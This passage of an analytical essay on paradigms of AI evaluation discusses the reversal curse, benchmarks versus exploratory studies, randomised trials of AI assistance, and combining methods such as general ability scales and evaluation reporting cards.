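Berglund and colleagues then tried to remove the effect by changing the training settings, using models of other sizes and from another family, enlarging the dataset, and adding facts about other people in both orders. None of these changes helped. After name-first training, the models gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one, so they had not learned the reversed fact even weakly. A model can still work out that B is A when "A is B" is in its prompt, so the failure does not come from an inability to make the inference.

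The evidence from real celebrities is weaker. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues call this result tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data.

Later work confirmed the basic effect and showed that it depends partly on how models are trained. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models with standard training still scored near 0% on reversed facts. Training that hides parts of a sentence and makes the model fill them in raised accuracy on the invented celebrities to 45.0% for one type of model and 86.4% for another. This worked only if the hidden parts sometimes included the name the model later had to recall. Even then, the models seemed to store each fact and its reverse separately.

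A model may also know a fact but have trouble retrieving it in one direction. *Distilling Directional Verification* (Seo and Lim, 2026) tested whether four small language models could identify a given parent's child from a list of 64 names. Ranking the candidates by how likely the parent's name was to follow each one put the correct child first for 88% of parents. Ranking them by how likely each was to follow the parent's name did so for 73%, even after a correction for common names.

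Researchers still disagree about what causes the reversal curse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes it to the order of words in training and reports that training on both orders largely removes it. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that models represent the same concept inconsistently and mix it with other concepts. Word order is unlikely to be the only cause, because *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites analyses in which models that read in both directions still have reversal failures. Left-to-right prediction does not make the curse unavoidable, since *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports overcoming it in left-to-right models by changing only the training data.

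Burden and colleagues worry that Exploratory studies rely on a few custom tests of narrow hypotheses, and that their results are hard to combine into a general account of a system. The Reversal Curse is a partial counterexample, because its precise claim gave other researchers something to reproduce, fix and explain. But it also illustrates the problem, since three years of work on one simple failure have not produced an agreed cause, let alone a general account of how models store facts.

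### Where Exploratory work ends and Benchmarking begins

Berglund and colleagues reported accuracy directly, whereas Construct-Oriented researchers might have begun with an established theory of memory or estimated a hidden "reversal ability". People who run benchmarks also report accuracy, but a benchmark score is not much use without another system to compare it with. The 0.1% in the reversal study matters because the same model scored 96.7% in the other direction, so the result would be interesting even if GPT-3 were the only language model in the world.

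*Melting Pot 2.0*, which the survey also calls an archetype of Exploratory work, fails this test. The paper (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite of more than 50 simulated environments and more than 250 test scenarios for groups of AI agents. Developers can train their agents in an environment as much as they like. The test scenarios then place those agents with unfamiliar ones in the same environment, where they may have to share a resource, compete or cooperate. The main score is the average reward of the agents under test.

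There is a case for the survey's label. Agapiou and colleagues want to understand the social abilities behind human cooperation, and they designed the scenarios to isolate how well agents cope with strangers. But they want to build those abilities into AI, and they don't test a hypothesis about how any particular system behaves. They say that the main score is for comparing algorithms and that all agents will be judged on a "common benchmark". They also publish baseline results for three algorithms.

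Other researchers have used it the same way. *CoDreamer* (2024) compares learning algorithms on four Melting Pot games but leaves out the part meant to measure social skill, the scenarios with unfamiliar agents. Melting Pot 2.0 therefore belongs mainly in Benchmarking.

The reversal test is also becoming a benchmark. Coda-Forno and colleagues used Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities as one of four "reversal benchmarks" for comparing training methods. The distinction between the two paradigms is real, but it applies better to how a test is used than to the test itself.

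### Measuring effects on people

A Real-World Impact study usually treats AI assistance as an intervention, like a drug in a medical trial. For the medicines chatbot, researchers might randomly assign 200 patients to use the chatbot and 200 to use the usual leaflet, then count how many take the right dose. If 80% of the chatbot group and 70% of the leaflet group do so, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 18. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the chatbot group was already more careful. The trial also detects failures that a benchmark would miss, such as patients misreading a correct answer.

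Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) departed from this design in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, one of the survey's two examples of the paradigm. They compared AI with people who had no help from it, paying 49 researchers to write one idea each for a project on prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of the same topics, discarded the roughly 95% that were near-duplicates and ranked the rest. Another program rewrote both sets of ideas in one style so that reviewers couldn't tell whether a person or the AI had written them.

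In 298 reviews, 79 researchers judged the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible. These reviews measured how good the ideas sounded, so the study team then tested the ideas in a randomised trial in which people carried them out.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas from the earlier study to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10 for the 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas.

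| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. Their final scores were also lower on every measure, but with only 43 projects those differences were not significant. The trial therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better. People spent about 19 fewer hours on the AI ideas, which could have hurt the results, although reviewers rated the code and the faithfulness to the original idea about equally in both groups.

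This trial comes closer to the paradigm because it measured what happened when people acted on an AI's output. It also illustrates the paradigm's main practical weakness, which is slowness. The results appeared in June 2025, when the model was already a year old.

### Has the smallest paradigm grown?

Burden and colleagues found only four Real-World Impact papers but expected the paradigm to grow significantly as AI became able to do more economically valuable work. Two papers from 2026 show signs of this growth. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* cites a 2026 trial in *Nature Medicine* by Bean, Payne and colleagues on LLMs as medical assistants for the public, as well as studies on reading fetal heart traces and sorting suspicious emails. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* draws on interviews with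 16 people who had run trials of AI assistance in fields such as biosecurity, education and labour.

These examples don't give a growth rate, because nobody has repeated the survey's count. The starting figure was also too low. Medical researchers extended their standard checklist for reporting trials to cover AI in 2020, and *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials* (2026) cites a scoping review of randomised trials of AI in clinical practice. Some of the apparent growth may just be AI researchers noticing work that medical researchers were already doing.

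The 2026 guidelines set out 33 recommendations, several of which address problems that drug trials rarely face. People in the control group may use a chatbot on their own, which shrinks the measured effect. The developer may also update the model during the trial. Researchers can keep using the original version, but then their results apply to a model that may be obsolete by the time they publish.

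The guidelines also recommend stronger evidence for new causal claims, with a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The imaginary chatbot trial, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not meet this threshold. In Si and colleagues' trial, the larger drop for AI ideas would meet it for excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, but not for novelty, where the p-value was 0.025.

Trials are slow and expensive, so researchers are tempted to simulate the participants. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten leading models on 809 measures of psychological, physical and social wellbeing. A language model played a teenage or adult user in each of 48,540 conversations, and another judged the replies. The models showed the beneficial behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%.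 In a sample that human experts reviewed, most of the experts agreed with the automated judge 83.3% of the time.

Despite its name, ImpactBench measures model behaviour, not effects on people. For example, it raises a model's score for guiding a student through a problem and lowers it for doing the homework. Earlier research suggests that guidance helps students learn, but no students were taught in these conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that evaluators ultimately need to relate such behaviour to validated human outcomes. A trial could do this by testing whether students learn more from models with higher scores. Until someone runs one, ImpactBench is better evidence that people want Real-World Impact evaluation than that such evaluation is growing.

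### Social effects that trials miss

Even a good trial measures only some of AI's effects on society. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call a system's immediate outputs first-order effects, the longer-term results of using it second-order effects, and broader changes in society third-order effects. Benchmarks capture only first-order effects. To study the others, Schwartz and colleagues recommend testing systems in ordinary use and involving the people they affect.

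A trial can measure second-order effects if it lasts long enough, but it has trouble when one person's use of AI affects someone else. Suppose half the applicants for a job get AI help with their letters and win more interviews. The trial would show a benefit, even though the interviews may have moved from one half to the other, and the benefit could vanish once everyone had the same help. The 2026 guidelines advise researchers to randomise whole groups, such as school classes, when people influence one another. Researchers can't do this for effects that spread across a national labour market, because they have no second one to use as a control group.

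*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh and colleagues, 2024) identified a "risk coverage gap", meaning that evaluators neglect many ethical and social risks. Burden and colleagues connect this gap with the small number of Real-World Impact papers, and they expect evaluations of the neglected risks to fall under that paradigm. More trials would help evaluate some of these risks, such as users becoming dependent on a chatbot or losing skills.

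*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson et al., 2022) describes gaps that trials would do little to fill, including whether people consented to the use of their data and how companies treat the workers who label it. Any such harm happens before the system has users, so a trial that compares users with non-users can't detect it. That requires an audit of how the developer built the system, and none of the six paradigms is designed for that.

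## The argument for combining the paradigms, and its objections

No single paradigm could settle whether to release the medicines chatbot, and Burden and colleagues think that evaluators combine paradigms too rarely. Their argument has four premises:

1. Different communities use the same words for different things.
2. The communities work in isolation.
3. Isolation does harm, because useful methods go unused and policy becomes unclear.
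4. One paradigm's strengths can make up for another's weaknesses.

"Paradigms of AI Evaluation" concludes that evaluators should build more bridging evaluations, which combine the methods of two or more paradigms in a single study. It also recommends that they apply several paradigms separately to the same question.

### Shared words and separate communities

The claim about terminology is the easiest to accept, because researchers use "capability evaluation" and "Evals" in different ways. Burden and colleagues themselves place one study in a "Capability-oriented" paradigm, which isn't one of their six names. They presumably mean Construct-Oriented.

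Still, people who use a word differently can read each other's work. Psychologists call a test reliable when it gives consistent results, and engineers call a machine reliable when it rarely breaks down, but neither group has much trouble understanding the other.

The survey's evidence of isolation is weak. Its clusters show that papers use different methods, but this doesn't establish that their authors lack contact, and the survey includes no citation analysis. Such an analysis would be fairly simple. Suppose Evals papers make up 10% of the evaluation literature. If researchers cited without regard to paradigm, about 10% of the evaluation papers cited in a typical Evals paper would also be Evals papers. If the share were 60%, that would be good evidence of insularity, while 15% would suggest ordinary specialisation.

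If every paper fits at least one paradigm, the survey's totals imply that at most six papers (under 5%) bridge two or more. Burden and colleagues say only that "a few" do.

Even that figure depends on how strictly Burden and colleagues labelled the papers. Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming study and Guinet and colleagues' exam could both count as partly Benchmarking, and looser labelling would have produced more bridges. Burden and colleagues also accept that developers of leading general-purpose models already use two of the paradigms together, with Benchmarking to assess capabilities and Evals to assess safety.

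### Whether isolation does harm

The policy example is the European Union's AI Act, which uses "evaluation" both for measuring what a model can do and for finding what could go wrong. Article 51 singles out general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which must be evaluated with appropriate technical tools. Article 55 requires the developers of those models to evaluate them to identify and reduce systemic risks.

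But each article states its purpose, so a careful reader can tell the two meanings apart, and "Paradigms of AI Evaluation" cites no company or regulator that has confused them. Choosing the right evaluation methods is harder. Reasoning tests may be relevant to Article 51, but they won't show whether a model helps people make weapons. Officials who write guidance on the Act could use a map of the available methods even if the researchers behind those methods already communicated well. Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the survey, now sits on the scientific panel of the EU AI Office, so he is well placed to advise them.

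As for unused methods, the survey found TEVV mostly in work on reinforcement learning and self-driving cars, and Evals and Exploratory work almost entirely in studies of LLMs. Burden and colleagues see this as a missed opportunity. They say it happened because each paradigm arose in response to a particular development in AI, and they admit that wider use would be technically challenging. For TEVV, the difficulty of defining harm mathematically seems a better explanation than the paradigms' isolation from one another.

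Statistics is a better example of the harm caused by isolation between paradigms. Psychologists and social scientists routinely report uncertainty, but few of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review did so when comparing results. These techniques are old and take little effort, so difficulty can't explain why so many benchmark designers ignore them.

The paradigms' isolation from one another is unlikely to be the main reason that evaluations disappoint the people who rely on them. A seminar at the Institute for Futures Studies took up a theme from the International AI Safety Report 2026, the growing gap between what evaluations measure and what decision-makers need to know. Part of that gap exists because behaviour in a test is limited evidence of behaviour in use, which would be true even if evaluators all read one another's papers.

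### What two bridging studies gain

In one of the survey's two examples of bridging evaluations, Perez and colleagues used language models in 2022 to write a large and varied set of test questions. Burden and colleagues count this as Benchmarking because the questions form a standard set, and as Evals because the aim is assurance about safety.

The medicines chatbot shows how such a combination can help. Pharmacists who attack it by hand may find five dangerous answers, but another team would find different ones, so developers can't tell from the count whether next month's version is safer. If a language model instead writes 2,000 risky questions, the developers can compare both versions fairly on the same questions. They might find that the current version answers 40 of them dangerously and the next version answers 20.

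The combination fixes one weakness of red-teaming but introduces several weaknesses of benchmarks. A pharmacist can follow up a half-successful attack, but a fixed list doesn't allow this, and publishing the list makes contamination more likely. The new version's 1% failure rate applies to questions that a language model produced, which may differ from the questions patients ask. Desai and colleagues' results for bias benchmarks also show that a standard format doesn't guarantee a meaningful score.

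In CogBench (2024), Coda-Forno and three other researchers combined Construct-Oriented and Exploratory evaluation. They put language models through psychology experiments that assess different constructs, and built a "cognitive phenotype", or behavioural profile. They also tested hypotheses, including whether RLHF makes models more human-like and whether larger models behave more like people.

Here the two methods need each other. "RLHF makes models more human-like" is too vague to test until someone chooses which human traits to measure, and the experiments supply those measures. But combining two methods helps only where their weaknesses differ, and both halves of the study depend on human psychology. If an experiment that measures caution in people measures something else in a language model, the profile is wrong, and so is any hypothesis test that uses it.

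Burden and colleagues present these studies as examples of how flexible evaluation methods are. They don't report whether either combination did better than its parts would have separately, which is the evidence their fourth premise needs.

### General scales

Three of the survey's four authors helped produce a much stronger test of that premise. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used questions from existing benchmarks to infer models' abilities. They describe this as a development of the Construct-Oriented paradigm, but since the questions come from Benchmarking, it seems reasonable to treat the work as a bridge between the two as well.

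They began by writing 18 rubrics, each rating one demand of a question from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, in a well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

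GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a common set of ratings, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's.

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that demand no other ability at a higher level. They plot the model's success rate against the level of demand for that ability and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If the medicines chatbot had an ability of 4 for medical knowledge but 2 for arithmetic, it would probably fail a dose calculation with an arithmetic demand of 4, and the developers would know that its weak arithmetic was the cause.

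Unlike a benchmark average, the ability score doesn't depend on how many of the questions are hard. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the questions dominated by natural science correctly, and its ability score was 4.3. If the testers added copies of the hardest questions to the set, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. The method also avoids a weakness of item response theory, which usually estimates difficulty from the answers of whichever systems took the test. Here the difficulty comes from the rubrics, so adding new models to the study doesn't change the old models' scores.

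The ratings also help explain results from Benchmarking. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also depended considerably on several other abilities and kinds of knowledge. This may be why Desai and colleagues couldn't separate reasoning tests from knowledge tests. Reasoning and knowledge could still be distinct even though the tests mix them.

### How well the scales predict

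Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor takes a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. Their main measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one that it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

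For comparison, they fine-tuned a small Llama model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | AUROC with demand ratings | AUROC with fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

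The ratings gave no advantage on familiar tasks and helped most when the whole benchmark was new. On new benchmarks, the estimated chances of success were also more realistic, differing from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the predictor for one model took 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

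The gains from adding psychological methods to benchmark data are real but uneven. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the two predictors scored almost the same on new benchmarks (0.71 and 0.70). Zhou and colleagues think they had too few very hard questions to show where such models fail. Models have improved greatly since then, so the scales will need harder questions to be much use for current models.

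The trained predictor learns from the ratings and from the model's past successes and failures, not from the ability profile. Zhou and colleagues say that comparing a profile directly with a task's demands also gives a prediction, but that a trained predictor works better. They attribute an important part of models' predictability to how unusual, long or guessable the questions are. The results therefore support the ratings more strongly than they support the claim that Llama has an ability of 4.3 for natural science.

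*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That figure calls for caution because the 2025 preprint gives GPT-4o's AUROC as 0.88 on familiar tasks, 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks, and AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct.

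The ratings have other uses. *Scales++* (2025) applies 16 of the scales to choosing a small set of questions to stand in for a whole benchmark. But the rubrics don't cover harmful tendencies, and nobody used the chatbots in a real setting. Success in combining Construct-Oriented evaluation with Benchmarking is weak evidence that combining, say, red-teaming with a randomised trial would work as well.

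### When one method is enough

Burden and colleagues accept that different decisions often need different methods. In their example, a company developing self-driving cars would want the strong guarantees of TEVV, while the developer of a program that recognises pets could rely on a benchmark of typical pictures. They recommend combining methods only "when appropriate". A randomised trial of the pet program would waste money, since the worst likely outcome is a misidentified pet.

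Adding methods can take a lot of work. Si and colleagues' trial of AI research ideas took researchers about 4,400 hours. Methods can also conflict. Red-teamers need to change their approach as they learn, whereas a trial is more credible if the researchers fix their plan in advance. For the medicines chatbot, separate studies seem safer than one bridging study meant to cover everything.

Separate studies can disagree, however, and Burden and colleagues give no rule for deciding between them. Suppose a new version of the chatbot raises the benchmark score from 87% to 90%, but patients in a trial are no more likely to take the right dose. The trial should count for more, because it measures what the developers care about. The choice is harder when a small trial shows no injuries but a red team finds one answer that could kill someone. The trial doesn't refute the red team's finding, because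 a rare failure could easily be missing from a small sample.

A shared way of reporting results would make such comparisons easier without forcing everyone to use the same methods. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers that propose evaluation practices or reporting standards and extracted 730 recommendations, which they used to develop a common format for recording what an evaluation measures and how the evaluators ran it. They also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, who differed in which details they needed. The resulting website presents the same records in separate views for researchers and policy readers.

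Evaluators can leave fields blank, which makes the format easier to adopt and lets them skip questions that don't suit their work, but also allows large gaps. Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 published results from 635 benchmarks, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

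Isolation between paradigms can't explain much of this, because the results all come from benchmarks. But when a company doesn't report the settings behind a benchmark score, the paradigms are still harder to combine, because nobody can tell whether the red team tested the same system.

### Teaching several methods and choosing new aims

Some of the work the survey calls for is now under way, though there is no evidence that the survey prompted it. Hernández-Orallo runs the International Programme on AI Evaluation, which scheduled online teaching from February to April 2026 and a final week in Valencia in May. More than 600 people applied for its 40 places, as Mason-Williams reports in *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (2026).

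The curriculum has modules on benchmarks, red-teaming, construct-based evaluation and real-world evaluation, which correspond to four of the six paradigms. It also has one on mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), which the survey excluded. Although the course is on capabilities and safety, it lists no module on TEVV, the paradigm that aims at formal guarantees.

Mason-Williams, a doctoral student who took part, concluded that the right evaluation depends on the question and that a one-size-fits-all approach should be abandoned. This conclusion supports choosing methods carefully more than combining them, although knowing several methods helps with both.

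In August 2026, *Science* published "The next Turing tests", by Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors. One of them is Katherine Collins, who led the mathematics study that serves as the archetype of Real-World Impact evaluation. The survey described how people evaluate AI without recommending any particular approach. The new article recommends what they should evaluate it for. It proposes three standpoints, which CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI, sets out:

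- *Diversity* is about whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, instead of how close it is to human-level intelligence.
- *Partnership* is about whether working with AI helps people to think and create, or makes them dependent and erodes their skills.
- *Systemicity* is about whether a use of AI benefits society as a whole, including people other than the user.

Existing methods could serve some of these aims. An ability profile like those of Zhou and colleagues would help an employer judge whether a system suits a role, and a long trial could show whether its users keep their skills. But choosing partnership as an aim is also a value judgement. A firm that wants to replace its staff may not care whether AI empowers them, and no test result can show that it should. Systemicity is harder to measure because, as with trials of effects on a national labour market, there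 is no control group.
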